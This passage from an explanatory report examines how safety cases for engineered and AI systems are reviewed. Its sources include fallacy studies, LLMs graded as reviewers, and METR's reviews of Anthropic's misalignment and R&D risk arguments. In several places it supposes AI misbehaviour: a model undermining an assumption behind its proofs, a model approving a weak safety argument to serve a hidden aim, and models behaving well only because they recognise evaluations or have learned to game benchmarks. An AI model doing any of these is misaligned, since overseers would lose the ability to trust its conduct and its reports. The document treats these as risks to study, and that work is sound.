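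The AI provers of 2026 do not answer this objection, because they make proofs easier to produce but do not make the model more accurate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts the same limit for machines with learned parts, since verification depends on models and assumptions from the design stage, which cannot cover every environment. It therefore recommends monitors, but adds that a monitor depends on correctly translating physical events into symbols.

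Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that they can be proved safe, instead of trying to prove things about whatever they have already built. For example, nobody can predict how long a hard search will take, but a program can stop the search after a fixed time and switch to a safe alternative, and engineers can prove that it will keep to that limit. Omohundro thinks developers should not expose the public to a system unless they can put provable bounds on its safety.

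Another participant in the discussion took ACAS X as evidence for a middle course, in which an AI system could follow a provably safe plan wherever a reliable model exists and act cautiously elsewhere. But deciding when a model is reliable, and what counts as cautious, would still require judgements that nobody can prove. Omohundro agreed that this approach would be better than current practice, but warned that every unproved part is a possible weakness.

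Omohundro suggests treating physical assumptions the way cryptographers treat theirs, by basing many proofs on a few standard assumptions that everyone can test. If one fails, everything that relies on it loses its guarantee. For example, encryption that relies on factoring being hard would not be secure against a large enough quantum computer. Omohundro also worries that a very capable AI system might deliberately create conditions in which a physical assumption fails.

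The reply works best where a system has few ways to cause harm and a safe state to fall back on. The taxiing plane can stop, and the office gate can refuse a message. Dickson's objection remains strong for a general assistant that gives advice to millions of people, because the harm would come from permitted actions and depend on what those people do next. A strict gate could prevent this harm only by blocking most of the advice.

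Neither side can yet say how likely a given model is to be wrong. Omohundro would like to attach a precise probability to each unproved assumption, but doubts that the philosophical foundations for this exist. Until they do, someone has to estimate the probability of each such assumption in a safety case by judgement.

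## Reviews of real safety arguments

A validity checker is useful only if real safety cases contain faults that it can detect. Reviewers have looked for faults in several published cases, from air traffic control to frontier AI models. They mostly found doubtful premises and missing evidence, which validity checking does not reveal.

### Three industrial safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tested whether faulty reasoning is common in safety arguments. They had suspected this since studying failed systems, including an altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major airline accident. They collected eight public safety cases and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. Two team members read each case separately, marked reasoning that looked faulty, and agreed on a joint list.

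The first case supports a European plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft. One of its claims is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training is valid. The diagram gives four premises for this claim, but only one is relevant. The other three state that someone has specified various parts of the training programme, which does not show that the design is valid.

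In the second case, engineers argue that a clay formation in Switzerland is stable enough to hold radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. Both reviewers found this argument the most convincing of the three. Its faults were omissions. For instance, the engineers write that they treated uncertainties conservatively but give no evidence that they did.

The third case covers all European airspace under a single traffic organisation. In one version of the argument, the whole airspace is safe because each region is safe. This leaves out handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions, where rules could fail even if every region follows its own. The same problem arises with two agents that are safe alone but not together.

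| Case | Pages reviewed | Faults found by reviewer A | Faults found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste repository | 22 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Both air traffic cases were preliminary, so later versions may have removed some of these faults.

The reviewers found surprisingly few of the same faults. Part of the difference arose because one bad inference recurs about 15 times in the first case, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages in that case, with no passage in common. Reviewer A, who had more training in logic, found a greater variety of faults.

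The overlap between the two reviewers' lists gives a rough idea of how many faults both missed. In the airspace case, reviewer B found 8 faults, including 4 of the 10 that reviewer A found. If B also found 40% of all the faults, there were 8/0.4 = 20, and 6 of them are on neither list. The estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to spot and that the reviewers worked independently. If some faults are hard for everyone to spot, the true number is higher.

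### Which of these faults logic exposes

A formal fallacy is still recognisable when letters replace all the statements, as in "A implies B, and B holds, so A holds", whereas an informal fallacy depends on what the statements mean. Graydon examined the seven types of fault in the three cases and judged that none is strictly formal.

| Type of fault | Number | Where the fault lies | What a validity checker can do |
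|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | A false rule from evidence to claim | Nothing, once the author states the rule |
| Unclear or misleading language | 10 | The meaning of a premise or claim | Nothing |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | Missing evidence | Report a gap only if a rule requires that evidence |
| Red herrings | 5 | Irrelevant premises | List which premises the proof did not use |
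| Generalising from too few examples | 4 | Missing evidence | Reject the step from "some" to "all", unless a rule permits it |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | Logic, or a false rule | Reject the step, unless a rule permits it |
| Treating safe parts as a safe whole | 2 | A false rule about the parts | Nothing, without a model of how the parts interact |

If an engineer translates the training argument into logic and gives a solver only the four premises and the claim, the solver finds a counterexample, because "someone has specified the programme" does not imply "the design is valid". But the solver also rejects the good steps of the safety case, since real evidence hardly ever implies a claim by logic alone. To get any step accepted, the engineer has to add a rule, such as "if someone has specified the training programme, its design is valid". The solver then accepts every step that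 has a rule, whether or not the rule is sensible.

Writing the rule down may still help, because a reviewer who reads it on its own is more likely to object than one who looks at four reassuring boxes in a diagram. But an author can get the same benefit by stating the rule in plain English, without a solver.

Ambiguity often survives translation. In Graydon's example, one premise states that Desert Bank is a bank and another that banks are next to rivers. The programming language Prolog, which uses Horn rules, derives that Desert Bank is next to a river. Each premise is true, but in a different sense of "bank", and the derivation follows the rules. A safety case with thousands of pages and many authors can easily use a word such as "record" or "failure" in two senses.

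Software can find some kinds of missing evidence if a standard lists what a case must contain. *Preventing Omission of Key Evidence Fallacy in Process-based Argumentations* (Ul Muram, Gallina and Gómez Rodríguez) covers arguments that a developer followed a prescribed process. It points out that such arguments cannot ensure that the evidence is sufficient for the claim. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) addresses automatic detection of fallacies more generally, because manual reviews require expensive experts.

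Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers but left out formal fallacies. They thought these were unlikely in safety arguments, since people can write purely deductive arguments formally and check them by machine. The omission did not affect their counts, because they compiled the list after their review, and the textbook they used during the review includes formal fallacies.

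The three cases still cannot show that formal faults are rare. The reviewers read only 33 pages, and a formal fault is most likely to go unnoticed in an argument of hundreds of steps. Graydon notes that nobody knows how well people spot formal fallacies in safety arguments. If people often miss them, a manual review will undercount them. Formal faults do appear in arguments that researchers write as examples. Holloway's control system example has an unconnected paragraph, and a policy in Zhao's framework affirms the consequent.

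### Graydon's survey

In 2015 Graydon looked for evidence that formalising safety arguments helps, searching four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument". One library returned 40,283 results for the second phrase, so Graydon considered only the first 60 results in such long lists. Graydon selected 72 papers by title and abstract and kept 20 after reading them in full.

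None of the 20 papers offered substantial evidence of a benefit, although six stated or implied that mechanical checking justifies more confidence in an argument. Only one, on medical devices, tried to show that there was a problem for a checker to solve. It cited the review by Greenwell and colleagues as evidence that logical fallacies are common, but the faults reported in that review were informal.

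One person selected and read the papers, so the survey may have missed some. It also predates CLARISSA, Trusta and the work in Lean, but the trials of those tools had no control groups, so they do not answer Graydon's question either.

Formalising has drawbacks that a comparison would have to include. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors consult a safety case for years, for instance to decide whether a change to the system is acceptable. Many of them never learned formal logic. Developers could keep an English version for these readers, but they would then have to update both versions after every change and check that they still mean the same thing. Graydon warns that formalisation could make systems less safe if misunderstandings cause more errors than the checker finds. In one of the surveyed security projects, some industrial partners saw no use in the formal part of the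 argument and wanted to go straight to the informal part.

Graydon also doubts that reviewers can leave the reasoning to a machine and judge the premises separately, because whether a premise is good enough depends on how it is used. For example, an engineer might measure how long a program takes to run without interruptions. That measurement is fine for comparing two versions of the program, but misleading in a proof that the program always meets its deadline in a system where interruptions are common. A reviewer who sees only the measurement cannot tell how the author means to use it.

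Graydon proposed five experiments:

- Ask one group to review an argument for informal fallacies only and another group to look for formal ones as well. The difference in time shows how much work a checker could save, and the number of formal fallacies missed shows how much it is needed.
- Measure how long people take to translate an argument into logic.
- Give readers from different professions a formal or an informal version of the same argument, and compare their reading speed and comprehension.
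- Compare how many mistakes people make when they fill in an argument template by hand and with a tool that checks their entries.
- Have assessors judge whether evidence is sufficient, some by following a diagram and others by removing a premise and rerunning a prover. Compare how long they take and how well they agree.

Greenwell and colleagues planned a related trial with students and professional engineers to test whether a list of fallacies improves reviews. The trial was not meant to test whether a solver improves them.

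Rushby largely accepts that the benefit of formal checking is unproven. In 2010 Rushby wrote that its value depends on whether unsound reasoning is a significant hazard in real safety cases, and called experiments on this the most important task for the future. According to Graydon, Rushby was the only author in the survey to acknowledge candidly that the benefit is a hypothesis. Rushby expects a benefit because theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own proofs. Expert reviewers are also scarce, so a machine should take over whatever part of their work it can.

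The comparison with proofs is imperfect. Subtle flaws are common in intricate reasoning, but if safety arguments are as simple as Rushby expects, their more likely formal fault is a plain omission that a reader overlooks in a document hundreds of pages long. Graydon's first experiment would measure how often that happens.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the English text of a safety case and comment on its meaning. *LLMs as Judges*, published in November 2025, tested this on four published cases, including one for self-driving software and one for a patient-controlled pain relief pump. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each reviewed every case separately on four criteria: whether the links between claims and evidence are clear, whether the structure is correct, whether the wording is complete and unambiguous, and whether the argument withstands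 criticism. With three prompt styles, each run five times, this produced 960 reviews.

The models also graded the cases from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). All the average grades were between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models agreed on individual cases only about as much as they would by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, depending on the criterion and the prompt. One model's grade for a case is therefore a poor predictor of another's.

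One person then rated all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, again with 1 as the best score. Prompts with step-by-step instructions and an example review worked much better than plain ones:

| Model | Plain prompt | Instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.53 |

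Usefulness was the weakest of the three qualities. With the better prompts, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.9 for usefulness on structural faults and a worse 2.8 to 3.0 on the other criteria. Ordinary software can find many structural faults more reliably than the models. For example, the models usually found at least half of the duplicate labels in a case, whereas a short program would find them all.

The pump case shows how a duplicate label can mislead a model. Its diagram uses the label G3 for two claims, that the design prevents giving too much of the drug and that it prevents giving too little. DeepSeek-R1 pointed out that the first claim has no supporting evidence and suggested suitable tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked evidence, although the diagram includes evidence for the second.

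The models' reviews also included doubts that no validity checker could produce. In the self-driving case, the same test logs support one claim about design and another about operation. One objection in DeepSeek-R1's review was that the logs might not cover both well enough. That is a possible defeater for a premise, and someone who knows the logs can settle it. Other objections wasted the reader's time, such as one model's criticism of documents that the case mentions but that it had not received.

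The study had no list of the real faults in each case, so it cannot show how many the models missed. Its scores reflect one knowledgeable reader's judgment of each review. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones probably write better reviews, but measuring that would require cases with known faults.

### Proposals for frontier models

AI developers have adopted the safety case format, so their arguments can contain the same faults. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer, Nicholas Gabrieli and colleagues propose dividing an AI deployment into subsystems. The developer first defines the deployment and the outcomes to rule out, then assesses each subsystem, and finally assesses how they could cause harm together. A case may argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers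 consider it safe.

The final step addresses the fault in the airspace case because it requires someone to consider handovers between the parts, though they may still miss some. "We have considered all harmful interactions" is a premise like C in the office argument, and under the proposal people still have to find the evidence for it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a stricter standard to the steps, called natural-language deductivism. The safety case's writer keeps the argument in English but adds premises until the conclusion must follow. For example, "The model failed every hacking test, so it cannot help criminals to hack" does not meet the standard until the writer adds the premise "a model that fails all these tests cannot help criminals to hack". That premise is open to doubt, since a better prompt might bring out the ability, but reviewers can now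 see it and look for defeaters. Reviewers read the argument to check that each step follows, so more people can take part than with formal logic, but they can still make mistakes in following it.

That paper also describes an attempt to quantify confidence in an argument about hacking. This was difficult, but it helped improve the argument, because people who have to give a probability for a premise notice when they do not know exactly what it means.

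*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues, from the standpoint of established safety engineering, that AI alignment researchers have borrowed safety cases without enough of the methods other industries use to build them. The criticism mainly concerns premises and evidence. For example, a systematic hazard analysis gives a developer grounds for stating that a list of dangers is complete. An argument without one may be valid but has little to support that statement.

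### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that serve much the same purpose as safety cases, and the evaluation organisation METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic sometimes revises a report while the review is under way. METR (2026) separately reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

In another February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from this model, or a less capable one, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR criticised the sample size of a survey and the granularity and framing of its questions, which are weaknesses in the evidence for a premise. Even if all 20 people in a random sample say that a model cannot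 do a certain job, up to 14% of the group they were drawn from might disagree, at 95% confidence.

METR also found a gap in the overall argument. This is the closest to a logical error of the weaknesses it identified. A checker might have exposed the gap, but only after someone had written the argument out as premises and rules.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August is 186 pages long and sets out its argument about misalignment more explicitly. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims:

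1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Mitigations are likely to work against known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. Mitigations are somewhat likely to work against unknown pervasive misalignment.
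7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately built in is low.

Claim 7 has the same role as premise C, the list of exits from the office. If the analysis missed a threat, a catastrophe can happen even when all the other claims are true.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

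The reviewers found that evidence is missing for the claims about misalignment. The conclusion still holds because other premises support it, but that support will weaken as models become more capable. The conclusion will then depend on the claims about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers found inadequate. A validity checker would give the same result before and after, because the argument's form does not change.

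METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could therefore check every step of the argument and still put too much trust in one of its premises. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

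METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also thought that the August report understated how much AI was accelerating research. This dispute is about whether a premise is true, and data from inside the company settle such disputes better than any analysis of the argument's form.

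The August report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude can read 186 pages quickly, but it belongs to the family of models under assessment. If it had a hidden aim, it might have reason to approve a weak argument, so its approval is poor evidence on the question the report has to answer. A specific objection from Claude is more useful, because people can check it themselves.

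Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying such claims is premature. AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. The eight claims have a clear structure, but they use words such as "low" and "somewhat likely", so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a claim is true.

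### How doubt adds up

Putting probabilities on the premises would make it clearer how uncertain the conclusion is. In the worst case, the doubts about the premises add up, as in the office argument. With 100 premises that are each 99% certain, the total is 100 × 1% = 100%, so the guaranteed lower bound on the probability of the conclusion is zero.

This worst case can occur. Suppose a company knows that exactly one of its 100 servers has a faulty lock but does not know which. Each server is 99% likely to be secure, but the 100 statements "Server 1 is secure", "Server 2 is secure" and so on together imply that every server is secure, which is false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg described this puzzle in 1961 with lottery tickets, each of which will almost certainly lose although one must win. Reviewers using Rushby's threshold method with a threshold of 98% would accept all 100 statements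 as settled. A consistency check reveals the problem only if someone has also entered the fact that one server is faulty.

If an argument has 100 independent premises, each 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the premises all fail on the same rare occasions, for instance because they rely on the same measuring instrument, the chance is 99%. Depending on how the errors are related, it can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

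A lower bound of zero means that the argument guarantees nothing at these levels of confidence. The system may still be safe, because the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a system with a badly tested gate may never leak a record. For an argument with 100 premises to guarantee 95% confidence in its conclusion, the average doubt about each premise can be at most 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Few tests of an AI model, and hardly any expert judgements, justify that much confidence.

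Each doubtful step in an English argument also adds doubt to the conclusion. Replacing one vague step with five explicit premises exposes doubt that was already there and lets reviewers work on each part of it, though the conclusion may look less certain as a result.

Separate lines of argument reduce the total doubt. Suppose the 100 premises form two arguments of 50 premises each, and either argument alone is enough to prove the conclusion. The conclusion is then at least 50% likely, compared with a lower bound of 0% for the single long argument. If all the premises are independent, each argument has about a 61% chance that all its premises are true. The chance that this holds for at least one of the two arguments is about 84%, compared with 37% for the single long argument.

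Anthropic supports its third claim, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training these models received, and an assessment of their alignment. It rates misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line, and as "very unlikely" overall. Whether the stronger overall rating is justified depends on how much the four lines overlap. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% probability of misalignment, and each line of evidence is three times as probable if the model is well aligned. Four independent lines would reduce the probability of misalignment to 1/(1 + 3^4), or about 1%. If all four reflect the same observation, they would reduce it only to 25%.

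The two lines of evidence probably overlap. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, presumably with tests similar to those it uses now. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, both lines of evidence are weaker.
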